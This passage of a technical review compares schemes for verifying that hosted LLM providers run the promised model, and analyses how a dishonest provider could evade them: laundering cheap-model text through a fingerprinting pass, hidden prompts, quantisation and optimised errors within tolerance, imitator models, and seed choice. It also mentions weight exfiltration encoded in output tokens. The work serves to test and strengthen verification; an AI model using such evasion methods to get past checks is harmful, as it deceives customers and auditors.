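The tests in which Gemma checked other models' answers were probably easier than they look. Ong and colleagues left out the reverse because Gemma has a larger vocabulary, so its answers contain token numbers that the other models don't have. This suggests that they passed token numbers between models without translating them, in which case the other models' answers turned into gibberish when Gemma processed them. The Llama models and INTELLECT-1 share a vocabulary, so tests among them don't have this problem.

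A provider could try to translate a cheaper model's hidden states into those of the promised model. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) tested this against a different kind of fingerprint. The provider passes a middle layer's hidden state through a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the state with a few active "features" out of many thousands. The provider then commits to the 32 strongest features at each token. The verifier compares them with expected values and measures the difference in units of the noise between honest runs.

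When the promised model was Qwen3-1.7B, the highest score in 112 honest runs was 1.5. Four other models scored between 52 and 81, even though Liu had fitted a linear map from each one's hidden states to those of the promised model. But the maps were poor. On new text, two of them predicted the promised model's states less accurately than guessing the average. Across three promised models, the scheme rejected all 17 substitutes, including some that Liu had trained to imitate the promised model's hidden states. The closest of these scored 4.2.

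It is unclear how well this would work on customers' text. The expected values come from 96 fixed test prompts, and Liu calculates that no set of 32 features can match all 96 closely enough to score below 37. The calculation depends only on the number of features, so it applies to honest records too. The honest scores of 1.5 or less must therefore come from runs on the test prompts.

### A hidden or altered prompt

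Ong and colleagues also tested providers that run the promised model but put a hidden instruction before the customer's prompt. A paragraph telling the model to recommend a brand of vitamins produced at least 95 exponent mismatches in every record. A sentence telling it to avoid opinions on homelessness and poverty produced at least 74, and "Always praise tacos" produced at least 67. All three results were well above the threshold of 38.

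The customers' prompts came from UltraChat, a large collection of general dialogues, so most answers presumably had nothing to do with vitamins, poverty or tacos. The records still changed, because attention makes every later token's activations depend on the keys and values of the hidden instruction, and the verifier's replay omits that instruction.

The number of mismatches fell as the instructions got shorter, so a small enough edit might pass the check. Three instructions are too few to show how small, and Ong and colleagues list minor prompt changes as an open problem.

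*TensorCommitments* tested smaller edits, such as swapping a single name or adjective. TOPLOC caught nearly all of the taco instructions in these tests, but the 48% advantage that the paper reports for its own scheme on altered prompts implies that TOPLOC caught at most about 68% of those, since 68 × 1.48 is roughly 100. (If the 48% means percentage points, the limit is 52%.)

The exact figures need an independent check. The paper reports an overall detection accuracy of 82.59% for TOPLOC, but the same table gives 0% for a verifier that receives the complete last-layer activations. These activations contain everything in a TOPLOC record, so a verifier that has them can't do worse than TOPLOC, and the 0% is probably an error.

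### Lower precision

TOPLOC's claim to detect changes of precision with 100% accuracy rests on a test of bf16 against fp32. The result depends on which format the verifier uses:

| Provider computes in | Verifier computes in | Most exponent mismatches | Mean mantissa difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | fp32 | 1 | at most 180 | passes |
| bf16 | fp32 | not reported | at least 27,892 | fails |
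| fp32 | bf16 | 14 | at most 4.38 | passes |
| bf16 | bf16 | 16 | at most 6.30 | passes |

A provider that promises fp32 and runs bf16 will pass if the verifier also runs bf16. The verifier's own rounding errors are then as large as the provider's, and the last two rows of the table look almost the same.

The difference is obvious in fp32. One bf16 step spans 65,536 fp32 steps, so rounding a number to bf16 moves it by 16,384 fp32 steps on average. The measured differences were larger because the provider had also rounded throughout the model. The threshold for the mean is 256, less than a hundredth of the smallest difference measured. Some of these records had no exponent mismatches, so the substitution was detectable only from the mantissas.

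This test has limited practical relevance because few providers promise fp32. Most serve large models in bf16 or a lower precision, and a provider that wants to save money will drop from 16 bits to 8 or 4.

### Quantised weights and caches

Ong and colleagues did only preliminary experiments with fp8. They could distinguish it from bf16, but they call the margin small and think reliable detection may require the provider and verifier to use the same hardware and attention kernel. They didn't test compressed KV caches.

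Karvonen and colleagues tested both 4-bit weights and an fp8 KV cache. The table shows how well Activation-DiFR detected them on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of their three models. The first column gives the ordinary AUC. The second gives the AUC over only the thresholds with a false positive rate below 1%, rescaled so that 0.5 is still chance and 1 is still perfect.

| Tokens | 4-bit weights, AUC | Below 1% false positives | fp8 KV cache, AUC | Below 1% false positives |
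|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.666 | 0.921 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Karvonen and colleagues detect 4-bit weights from two tokens with an AUC above 0.999. At the false positive rates a marketplace could accept, the AUC is 0.985 with two tokens, which corresponds to catching about 97% of cheating batches, and 1.000 with four. Detecting the fp8 cache takes about 16 tokens.

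A control in the same data shows why the second column matters more. Using the wrong random seed changes which tokens the provider picks, but it can't affect the comparison of hidden states, because both sides process the same text. Activation-DiFR should therefore have an AUC of 0.5 for a wrong seed, but with a single token its AUC was 0.85.

This is probably because the detector learned to recognise the dishonest providers' hardware, as also happened with token probabilities. At false positive rates below 1%, the figure for the wrong seed falls to 0.508, close to chance. The same artefact may explain much of the 0.921 for an fp8 cache with one token.

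The tokens in these batches also came from a large pool of answers. Neighbouring tokens from a single answer share errors, so they probably provide less evidence.

Token-DiFR, which needs only the text and the random seed, takes far more tokens. For 4-bit weights, it reached 0.977 at false-positive rates below 1% with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000. For the fp8 cache, it reached 0.930 with 3,000 tokens and 1.000 with 10,000. Most tokens give no evidence of quantisation, because a quantised model usually picks the same token as the original.

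On all three models, storing the weights in fp8 raised Token-DiFR's scores slightly less than storing the cache in fp8 did. The cache results are therefore a rough guide to fp8 weights, though fp8 weights may be a little harder to detect.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues also checked five companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each one 2,000 prompts at temperature 0 and scored about 500,000 tokens of answers with Token-DiFR. For comparison, they ran the model themselves in bf16, with an fp8 cache, with fp8 weights and with 4-bit weights.

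Groq's score fell between those of the bf16 model and the fp8 cache, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of the fp8 weights it advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. The high scores indicated a difference, but finding this likely cause required manual inspection.

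### Whether the threshold or the fingerprint is at fault

Karvonen and colleagues write that TOPLOC's fixed threshold fails to detect quantisation. But after calibrating a classifier for the model, they could detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly from TOPLOC's fingerprints of a few tokens.

TOPLOC's threshold of 38 mismatches has to be high enough for the worst honest record to pass on any of the models and setups that Ong and colleagues tested. Across honest records, the number of largest entries that differed between the provider and the verifier had a median of about a tenth of its maximum. Quantisation can therefore make a typical record several times worse and still leave it well below the threshold.

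Suppose that honest records have 2 mismatches on average and quantised ones have 5, both with a standard deviation of 3. A threshold of 38 mismatches would almost never catch the quantised model. But a 500-token answer has 16 records, and averaging them reduces the standard deviation to 0.75. A threshold of 3.5 on that average would misclassify about 2% of answers in each direction. Averaging over four answers would reduce the error rate to about 1 in 30,000.

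Most of TOPLOC's weakness on quantisation therefore comes from judging each record separately and using the same limit for every model. A verifier can fix both problems without changing what the provider stores. Activation-DiFR's fingerprints are still more compact, but saying that TOPLOC "fails" and Activation-DiFR "detects" greatly overstates the difference.

The calibrated results are somewhat optimistic, because Karvonen and colleagues trained each classifier on the same kind of cheating it later had to detect. A real verifier doesn't know what a provider has changed. This probably matters little for quantisation, since the classifier uses a single score and mainly has to choose a cut-off. It could matter more for changes that affect only a few tokens, where a different way of averaging works better.

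### Fine-tuning, merged adapters and missing layers

The evidence is weakest for small changes to the weights. Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning to be significantly harder to detect than a change of model, and they leave it to future work. No published test appears to cover a provider serving a lightly fine-tuned version of the promised model.

The same seems to be true of merged adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of an existing model, and a provider can add it to the original weights without making the model larger or slower. Liu's tests used LoRA adapters, a common type, to try to bring a substitute's hidden states closer to those of the promised model. The substitute was either a smaller model or, in one case, the instruction-tuned version of the promised model. A provider that adds an adapter to the promised model instead starts from a perfect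 match and moves away from it, so Liu's results don't show how large such a change must be before the scheme detects it.

*TensorCommitments* comes closest to testing whether a merged LoRA adapter would be caught. It lists low-rank edits to the weights, the form a merged adapter takes, among the changes that TOPLOC misses. But its main comparison doesn't separate these edits from other changes, and an edit designed as an attack may behave differently from an adapter trained for a task.

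A fine-tune that matters to customers may move the hidden states less than harmless quantisation does, because the effect on the text depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of the hidden state and that token's vector. Suppose two tokens score 10.0 and 9.8, and the difference between their vectors has length 1. Moving the hidden state by 0.3 along that difference, towards the second token, reverses the ranking, and fine-tuning can learn to make this change.

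Quantisation errors point in many directions. If those directions were random, an error of length 2 in a vector of 4,096 entries would typically change the gap between the two scores by only 2/√4,096, or 0.03, and the ranking would stay the same. Activation-DiFR measures the length of the change, so it would give this harmless error a score nearly seven times as high as the fine-tune. A threshold set high enough to allow quantisation would then allow the fine-tune too.

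Fine-tuning can also affect only some answers. A model trained to recommend one brand of vitamins might answer questions about geometry almost exactly as before. If the change affects 1 answer in 1,000, a random sample of 100 answers will probably include none of the affected ones. Averaging scores over many answers doesn't help much, since the unaffected ones dilute the signal.

Heavier fine-tuning should be easier to detect. Anchuri and colleagues found clear differences between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, especially in the late layers that most fingerprints use. Without training new models, researchers could measure where detection begins to fail, because many developers have published fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B with their weights.

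Removing layers has received slightly more attention. Ong and colleagues argue that a pruned or smaller model is unlikely to reproduce the promised model's last hidden states, and that any model that did reproduce them would perform just as well. The second claim holds for an exact match, but a verifier accepts approximate matches, and the two-token example shows that a small difference can change the answer.

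*TensorCommitments* tested providers that skip a block of layers or replace it with an approximation that takes less compute. Its advantage over TOPLOC was largest for the approximation, which can leave the last hidden state almost unchanged. Neither Ong and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested pruned layers, or a KV cache that saves memory by discarding old tokens.

In the table below, the figures for the two DiFR schemes are AUCs at false positive rates below 1% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. TOPLOC's results use its fixed thresholds.

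| Change | Scheme | Tokens needed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | TOPLOC | 32 (one record) | High: at least 125 of 128 exponents differ |
| Hidden system prompt | TOPLOC | 32 | High for the three prompts tested: at least 67 differ |
| bf16 instead of fp32 | TOPLOC | 32 | High if the verifier computes in fp32, otherwise none |
| 4-bit weights | Activation-DiFR | 2 to 4 | High: 0.985 to 1.000 |
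| 4-bit weights | Token-DiFR | 300 to 1,000 | High: 0.977 to 1.000 |
| fp8 KV cache | Activation-DiFR | 16 | High: 0.998 |
| fp8 KV cache | Token-DiFR | 3,000 to 10,000 | Moderate to high: 0.930 to 1.000 |
| fp8 weights | TOPLOC | Unknown | Low: small margin in preliminary tests |
| One name or adjective changed in the prompt | TOPLOC | Unknown | Low: misses at least about a third |
| Skipped or approximated layers | TOPLOC | Unknown | Low: one test, by a rival scheme's developers |
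| Light fine-tuning or a merged adapter | Any | Unknown | Unknown: no direct test found |

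## Text written by one model and fingerprinted by another

In the tests behind the detection results so far, the same model wrote the answer and produced the record. But a provider can write the answer with a cheap model, then make the record by running the promised model once over the prompt and the finished text. That record will pass because the verifier does exactly the same thing in its replay.

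On matching GPUs, such a record may agree with the replay better than an honest provider's record does, because it and the replay both come from prefill passes. Flagging suspiciously close matches wouldn't help for long, since the provider could add a little noise.

Ong and colleagues concede that TOPLOC can't detect when one model writes the text and another fingerprints it. They call this "speculative decoding", which is also the name of a legitimate technique. Song (2026) uses a better name, "laundering", in *FlashProve-Next*, a design for proving individual API responses. Ong and colleagues say that catching it requires a check on the sampling algorithm, and Prime Intellect later added such checks to its INTELLECT-2 training run. According to Karvonen and colleagues, activation checks prove "reconstructability", meaning that the promised model computes these hidden states when it reads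 this text, but not that the promised model chose the text.

A provider can use laundering to hide more than a change of model. TOPLOC detected the hidden instruction to praise tacos only because the provider made its record while the instruction was in place. The provider could have generated the answer with the instruction and then made the record from a second pass without it. The same method also hides a fine-tuned model, a different temperature, or text copied from elsewhere. In these cases the provider may not be trying to save money, and an advertiser could pay for the extra pass.

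### What the second pass costs

Song claims that recomputing a valid run afterwards costs at least as much as honest inference, much as Karvonen and colleagues argued for Activation-DiFR. This is roughly true if cost is measured in multiplications, since a token takes about as many in prefill as in decode. But providers pay for GPU time, and prefill often has 3 to 5 times the throughput of decode, by Karvonen and colleagues' own figures.

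Suppose that decoding a token with the promised model costs 1 and prefilling a token costs 1/*s*. For a prompt of *P* tokens and an answer of *N* tokens, honest service costs *P*/*s* + *N*, and the second pass costs (*P* + *N*)/*s*. If the cheap model costs a fraction *c* of honest service, the total cost of laundering, as a share of honest service, is

*c* + (*P* + *N*)/(*P* + *sN*).

The table shows this share for a cheap model with *c* = 10%.

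| Prompt length | Prefill 3 times as fast | Prefill 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 43% | 30% |
| Same as the answer | 60% | 43% |
| Ten times the answer | 95% | 83% |

A provider that answers short questions can therefore save more than half its costs and still pass every activation check. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts the advantage of prefill at 3 to 10 times, so the cost could fall to as little as 20% of an honest provider's. Cheating is much less attractive with long prompts, because the honest provider also spends most of its time on prefill.

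The saving also depends on the substitute's cost. When the prompt is negligibly short, laundering saves money only if the substitute costs less than 67–80% of honest service. When the prompt is ten times as long as the answer, the limit falls to 15–27%. A small model easily meets the first limit. An fp8 KV cache alone probably doesn't cut costs enough to meet it, so a provider with only that shortcut would lose money by laundering its text.

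These figures apply when the provider must make a record for every answer. If it had to make records only on request, and 1% of answers were checked, the compute for the second pass would fall to at most about 0.3% of that for honest service on short prompts.

The provider also needs enough memory to load the promised model. A large company could keep it on a few machines that prefill the text generated by all the others. Someone with a single consumer graphics card can't do this for a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes 140 GB in bf16. A provider that never runs the promised model has to invent the hidden states or use another model's, which TOPLOC easily catches. Activation checks therefore set a minimum on the memory and computation needed to cheat, even though they don't show which model wrote the text.

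### When the large model has the last word

In legitimate speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model processes them in one parallel pass. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the draft model and the large model assign to a token. The large model's server accepts each proposed token with probability min(1, *q*/*p*). At the first rejection, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(*q* − *p*, 0) and discards the rest of the draft. If it accepts the whole draft, it samples one more token from the large model.

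This procedure preserves the large model's probabilities exactly. Suppose the draft model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the large model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When the draft model proposes the first token, the server accepts it 5/7 of the time, which contributes 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5. The server always accepts the other two, which contributes 0.2 and 0.1. Rejections make up the remaining 0.2, and the replacement rule splits them evenly between the second and third tokens. The totals are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same as the large model's probabilities.

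Karvonen and colleagues say that speculative decoding often makes generation 2 to 3 times as fast. Speculative decoding isn't a substitution, because the customer loses nothing.

Some providers may use "lossy" variants of speculative decoding, which accept draft tokens more readily to save more time. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) measured a wide range of these variants and found that the success of jailbreaks and prompt injections rose much faster than the model's usefulness declined. Laundering is the extreme case, in which the provider accepts every draft token and runs the large model only to make the record.

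Song points out that laundering becomes legitimate speculative sampling if every token in the final text complies with the large model's sampling rule. Activations can't show whether the tokens comply, so they can't distinguish laundering from speculative sampling.

### Recomputing the choice of each token

Token-DiFR checks the tokens directly, using the shared random seed to recompute which token the promised model would have picked at each position.

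The method relies on the Gumbel-max trick, which vLLM and many other engines use for sampling. For each token *i* in the vocabulary, the engine draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 from the seed and converts it into noise *g*ᵢ = −ln(−ln *u*). It adds the noise, multiplied by the temperature *T*, to the token's logit ℓᵢ (the model's raw score for it):

*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ.

The engine then picks the token with the largest *z*. Over many seeds, it picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it at temperature *T*, but with a fixed seed the choice involves no randomness.

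If the verifier's largest total belongs to token *t̂* and the provider claims token *t*\*, the Token-DiFR score is

min(*z*(*t̂*) − *z*(*t*\*), Δ),

where Δ is the clipping level. The verifier computes both totals from its own logits. Sampling settings often exclude unlikely tokens altogether, and a claimed token that the verifier would have excluded gets the maximum score.

Here is an example with three tokens at temperature 1:

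| Token | Verifier's logit | Noise from the seed | Total | Score if the provider claims it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "large" | 2.0 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| "big" | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0 |
| "huge" | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Suppose a cheaper model gives the three tokens logits of 2.6, 1.2 and 0.3. With the same noise, its totals are 2.3, 1.8 and 1.4, so it picks "large", which scores 0.4. Without the seed, "large" would look plausible, because the promised model gives it a 57% probability and "big" only 35%. The verifier can tell it's wrong only because the seed's noise makes the promised model pick "big".

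An honest provider's logits might differ from the verifier's by 0.02. This changes which token is chosen only when two totals are nearly equal, and the score is then tiny. The verifier also replays the provider's text, so a mismatch at one token doesn't cause mismatches at later ones.

Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens match between honest runs. This holds for the two 8-billion-parameter models but not for every honest run of Qwen3-30B-A3B. A wrong seed still gives the same token 76–85% of the time, because the model often assigns nearly all the probability to one token.

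Text from a 4-bit copy matches the promised model on 92–93% of tokens, so Token-DiFR needs about 300 tokens to detect it. The provider can't lower the score by running the correct model over the text afterwards, because Token-DiFR ignores the provider's activations. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test text from a smaller model, but it should disagree with the promised model more often than a 4-bit copy does.

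Research on the theft of model weights also gives evidence that a fixed seed leaves little freedom in choosing tokens. An attacker who controls a server could smuggle out a model's weights by encoding them in the words the model outputs. Rinberg and colleagues score tokens the same way Token-DiFR does, and estimate that this slows such an attacker by a factor of more than 200 on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

A check on tokens needs a strict threshold because even text from the wrong model or seed mostly matches. *FlashProve-Next* also tests whether tokens follow the sampling rule, but by default it accepts an answer even if just under half of them break it. In Karvonen and colleagues' data, a 4-bit copy with the right seed disagrees on only 7–8% of tokens, and the original model with the wrong seed disagrees on 15–24%. After laundering, both would pass at the default threshold, and the 4-bit text would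 pass even at 10%, the strictest threshold for which Song calculates the cost.

### A small change of temperature

Token-DiFR did not detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the verifier pooled several honest setups. With the same seed, the model at temperature 1.1 still picks the verifier's token 99% of the time, more often than an honest provider on A100s does. At false positive rates below 1%, the AUC stays at about 0.5 even with 10,000 tokens.

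Karvonen and colleagues say that combining the scores differently restores good performance on small deviations. They demonstrate this by counting only the most extreme scores, but they test it on a simulated sampling bug, not on the temperature change. Checking the provider on matching hardware is more reliable.

### Why average probability is easier to fool

A simpler check on the text needs no seed. The verifier computes the promised model's probability for each token in the answer and averages the negative logarithms. This average, called cross-entropy, is low when the model assigns high probabilities to the tokens. In the example above, "large" contributes −ln 0.57, or about 0.56.

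Cross-entropy detects the temperature change that Token-DiFR misses, because a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. It also detects many sampling bugs. However, Karvonen and colleagues estimate that it requires 5 to 10 times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect changes such as quantisation.

The main weakness of cross-entropy as a test is that a provider can adjust the mean. On Llama 3.1 8B, honest text had a mean cross-entropy of 0.50 or 0.51, and text from a 4-bit copy had 0.56. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the 4-bit model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.89, the model chose likely tokens more often and the mean fell to 0.46. Detectors based on cross-entropy then did little better than chance. Token-DiFR still worked, and its mean score for the 4-bit text rose slightly, from 0.04 to 0.05.

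The experiment may somewhat exaggerate how badly cross-entropy fails. The adjusted text was below the honest average, and the detectors flag only unusually high values. A test that also flagged unusually low values might have caught it, given enough tokens. But a provider could then choose a temperature between 0.89 and 1.0 that brings the average closer to the honest value.

Other checks that compare only the overall distribution of outputs have the same weakness, because many different texts have the same average. A check that uses a fixed seed allows very few texts. The two kinds of check still work well together, since lowering the temperature to pass a cross-entropy check doesn't improve a provider's Token-DiFR score.

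### Does LOGIC catch the switch?

Singh claims that LOGIC's log-probability records expose providers who process the prompt with the promised model but generate text with a smaller one, because the smaller model's log-probabilities for the generated text will differ from the verifier's.

This assumes that the provider reports the smaller model's log-probabilities. A provider could instead run the promised model over the finished answer and report that model's log-probabilities. These would match the verifier's as closely as an honest provider's do, so LOGIC would accept the answer. LOGIC also doesn't test whether the tokens were plausible choices, so a provider could fabricate the whole text, which Singh also lists as an attack.

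LOGIC therefore has the same gap as TOPLOC, and Rinberg and colleagues classify both as proofs of reconstructability. LOGIC's random positions catch only the careless version of the attack, which TOPLOC's decode records also catch.

### Seeds, samplers and speculative decoding

Token-DiFR adds no computation to generation, but it needs the provider's cooperation. The provider has to let customers set a seed for each request, and the verifier has to know how the engine turns that seed into noise. If the provider chose the seed, it could try many and keep the one that made its text look best to the verifier. *FlashProve-Next* explicitly leaves a similar attack out of scope.

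The sampling method also matters. HuggingFace's software lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws one random number, and picks the token whose interval contains it. vLLM uses a different method, so the same seed can produce a different token. Karvonen and colleagues give a separate score for HuggingFace's method and recommend that providers of open models agree on a standard sampler.

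At temperature 0 the noise disappears from the formula, so the verifier needs no seed. Anyone with the weights can test a provider this way today, but a dishonest provider could serve the promised model only to requests at temperature 0. Customers of closed models can't run such checks because they have neither the weights nor the hidden prompts needed for a replay.

Speculative decoding complicates the check because an honest provider's token may not have the largest total. For the standard algorithm, Karvonen and colleagues propose that the provider record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or a bonus. This record takes two bits per token, or 125 bytes for a 500-token answer. The verifier then runs both models over the text and calculates how probable each token was, given the seed and the recorded case. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested this, and other speculative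 algorithms would need their own rules.

A provider could avoid the extra record by accepting a draft token only when the large model picks the same token with the shared noise. Apart from numerical error, the text would then be identical to that from ordinary decoding with the same seed, and Token-DiFR would work unchanged. The provider would lose some speed, because the standard rule accepts as many draft tokens as possible without changing the large model's probabilities.

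## Attacks that stay inside the tolerance

TOPLOC accepts a record even if 38 of its 128 exponents are wrong. The easiest way to exploit this is a shortcut that adds little error, such as quantising the weights. A provider could also design its errors to change an answer while looking like noise.

Laundering doesn't need any tolerance, because the promised model produces the record. Errors designed to stay within the tolerance matter more in schemes such as TAO that check how the model computed its output. They could also help a provider that can't afford to run the promised model at all.

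### What a TOPLOC record leaves open

The 38 mismatched entries can have any values. The other 90 need the right exponents, but their mantissas can be off by an average of 4–8% of the value. For Llama 3.1 8B, the record contains almost no information about the remaining 99.9% of the entries in a group of 32 tokens. Ong and colleagues write that their experiments saved the 128 largest values every 32 tokens. If those values all come from one token, the record covers about 3% of that token's entries and none from the other 31 tokens. Their library instead selects the 128 entries from the whole group.

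The model uses all 4,096 entries of a hidden state to score the next token, so entries outside the record still affect the text. As with fine-tuning, the direction of an error matters as well as its size. An error designed to favour one token over another can shift the gap between their scores 64 times as much as random noise of the same size typically does. Measuring the noise from honest providers therefore doesn't show how much a dishonest one could change within the tolerance.

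A provider can't simply run a cheaper model on the tokens left out of a record, because attention at every layer uses the keys and values of earlier tokens. Wrong keys and values at the omitted tokens therefore change the hidden states at later recorded tokens. The instruction to praise tacos changed every record in the same way, though it was only four tokens long.

This protection is incomplete. A small error at one token shrinks when attention at later tokens averages it with the values of many other tokens. The model computes a token's final set of keys and values before it finishes the last layer, and an error introduced after that point affects only the choice of the next token, which TOPLOC doesn't check.

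### Optimised attacks on TAO

*TAO* tests deliberate errors by simulating an attacker who knows the model, the input and all the error limits. The attacker can alter any intermediate result but not the weights. An optimiser searches for alterations that would make the model choose a particular wrong answer while keeping every operation within its limit.

The tests covered BERT-large, which classified short texts, ResNet-152, which classified photographs, and Qwen3-8B, which predicted the next token of web text. For each input, the researchers ranked the possible wrong answers by how far they scored below the model's own choice, divided them into fifths, and targeted one random answer from each fifth. This gave 1,250 attacks per model against the measured thresholds and 2,500 against the theoretical bounds. The table shows the range of success rates across the five groups.

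| Limit on each operation | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured threshold | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Measured threshold, loosened threefold | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Theoretical bound, random rounding errors | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Theoretical bound, worst-case rounding errors | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |

The 0.6–2.4% success rates for Qwen3-8B amount to 38 successes in 2,500 attempts. These attacks might still fail in a dispute, because TAO sends results within the theoretical bound to a committee, which applies the measured thresholds.

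The measured thresholds are much harder to exploit because they limit the whole distribution of errors. TAO sets a limit at each of 22 percentiles, so that, for example, half of the errors must be below one value and 90% below another. (The threefold loosening is probably TAO's normal setting, since it multiplies its measured percentiles by 3 before using them.)

The attacks on Qwen3-8B aimed at extremely unlikely tokens, which makes the 0% less impressive. In the easiest group, attacks against the thresholds that had not been loosened narrowed the score gap by 0.77 on average, or about 4%. The full gap was therefore around 18, so the target was tens of millions of times less likely than the model's own choice.

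With the thresholds loosened threefold, the attacks narrowed the score gap by about 2. That would be enough to promote a token one-seventh as likely as the model's first choice, if an attacker could shift the scores of close competitors as easily. Shifting those scores may be harder, because close competitors often have similar vectors.

A challenger who reran the whole model would easily notice a shift of 2, since honest errors in these fp32 tests were typically around 0.00001. In TAO, however, such a difference only opens the dispute. An attacker who spreads the error thinly over thousands of operations could still win, because the final ruling concerns a single operation.

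### Why low precision leaves more room

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, looked for the smallest error that changes a model's prediction, even if only to the second most likely token. They tested this on their own system, AFTUNE, which checks both fine-tuning and inference.

AFTUNE divides the model's layers into blocks. The provider saves the activations at the boundaries between blocks and commits to them with hashes. Later, the customer picks a few blocks to check. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner can't tamper with, reruns each of these blocks from its saved input. If the saved output is *y* and the recomputed output is *ŷ*, the score is the relative error

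‖*ŷ* − *y*‖ / ‖*y*‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector.

In bf16, a provider could change the prediction in many configurations with an error within or close to the range of honest recomputation errors. Any threshold strict enough for this check to catch the change would have rejected too many honest runs. Switching to fp32 made the honest errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, far below the smallest error that could change the prediction in every configuration. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend fp32 as the minimum precision for verifying inference. They found that fp64 gives more separation than verification needs.

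Attacks on later layers needed smaller errors because fewer layers lie between the error and the output. This is a concern for fingerprints of the last hidden state, where a small error can directly change the next token.

Jin and colleagues doubt that a provider could use this attack in a live service, because finding the right errors means solving an optimisation problem, with repeated passes backwards through the model, while the customer waits. They call this time limit a practical mitigation, not a security guarantee. *TAO* assumes that a targeted attack costs the provider far more than the customer pays. These arguments apply to a provider that wants to save money, but someone who wants to change the outcome of one loan application might accept the cost, and an overnight batch job would leave plenty of time.

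They also tested whether a provider could hide harmful weight changes within the tolerance for fine-tuning. Here bf16 was precise enough to detect the attacks they tried, because even an attack on a single example required weight changes orders of magnitude larger than the errors of honest providers.

The same concern applies to TOPLOC's bf16 thresholds. *TensorCommitments* describes errors designed to keep the largest last-layer entries within TOPLOC's margin while changing the meaning of the answer, for example by replacing a name. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (2026) tests deliberately altered computations against TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR, TAO and another scheme, SENTINEL.

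### The chance that a wrong result passes

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for how often an error larger than the tolerance escapes detection. In their system, VeriAttn, a GPU that the customer doesn't trust computes the attention, and a TEE in the same server checks the results before using them.

Much of attention consists of multiplying matrices. To check whether a matrix C really is the product of A and B, the TEE uses a secret vector *w* of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. It compares C*w* with A(B*w*), which takes much less work than multiplying A by B. If C is correct, the two results differ only by rounding. If one row of C has an error of length σ, the difference in that row is a random number with standard deviation σ. The result passes if this number is no larger than the tolerance ε, which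 happens with probability

2Φ(ε/σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. If several rows are wrong, the formula, with the largest row error as σ, gives an upper limit. Repeating the check with independent vectors multiplies the probabilities:

| Error as a multiple of the tolerance | Passes one check | Passes ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 63% |
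| 1 | 68% | 2% |
| 2 | 38% | 0.007% |
| 10 | 8% | about 1 in 100 billion |

A second check covers the exponentials that attention computes from its scores. The TEE raises each exponential to a secret whole-number power, multiplies the results, and takes the logarithm. For scores of 1 and 2 and powers of 3 and 5, the logarithm should be 3 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 13. Errors in several exponentials could cancel exactly, but the chance is at most 1 in *N*, where *N* is the number of powers the TEE chooses from.

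Chen and colleagues set each tolerance at twice the largest difference they had seen in honest runs. They tested the two checks on Qwen3-14B, in prefill and in decode, with 1,000 corrupted and 1,000 honest runs in each case. The checks caught every corrupted run and rejected no honest one. However, they corrupted the runs by changing random entries by about 1% (or by 0.01 for entries below 1), and did not design these errors to avoid detection.

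Errors well below the tolerance will usually pass, and Chen and colleagues treat them as normal variation. To show that this variation is harmless, they generated 100 tokens after a 6,000-token prompt on each of four models. VeriAttn always chose the same token as standard inference, and the scores differed by at most 0.0031. But these runs also contained no deliberate errors, so they don't show what an attacker could do by using the whole tolerance.

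### Could a small model imitate the last layer?

Ong and colleagues argue that any model able to imitate the promised model's last hidden states would perform just as well, except perhaps when the promised model is under-trained.

This argument doesn't hold for TOPLOC's fixed thresholds, because the imitator needs to reproduce only about 90 entries per record, not complete hidden states, and only on the text that the provider serves. A company that summarises insurance claims, for example, would only need an imitator that works on insurance claims.

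The imitator also doesn't have to write the answer. Another cheap model could write it, and the imitator could then read the finished text and predict the large activations. Predicting part of a hidden state is a different task from choosing good words, so a model could predict activations well and still write badly. Ong and colleagues' conclusion that the customer would lose nothing doesn't follow.

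The prediction would still have to be quite accurate. Knowing which entries are large and guessing their exponents wouldn't be enough, because two random mantissa fields differ by 43 steps on average and TOPLOC's limit is 10. A threshold calibrated for the model would be even stricter.

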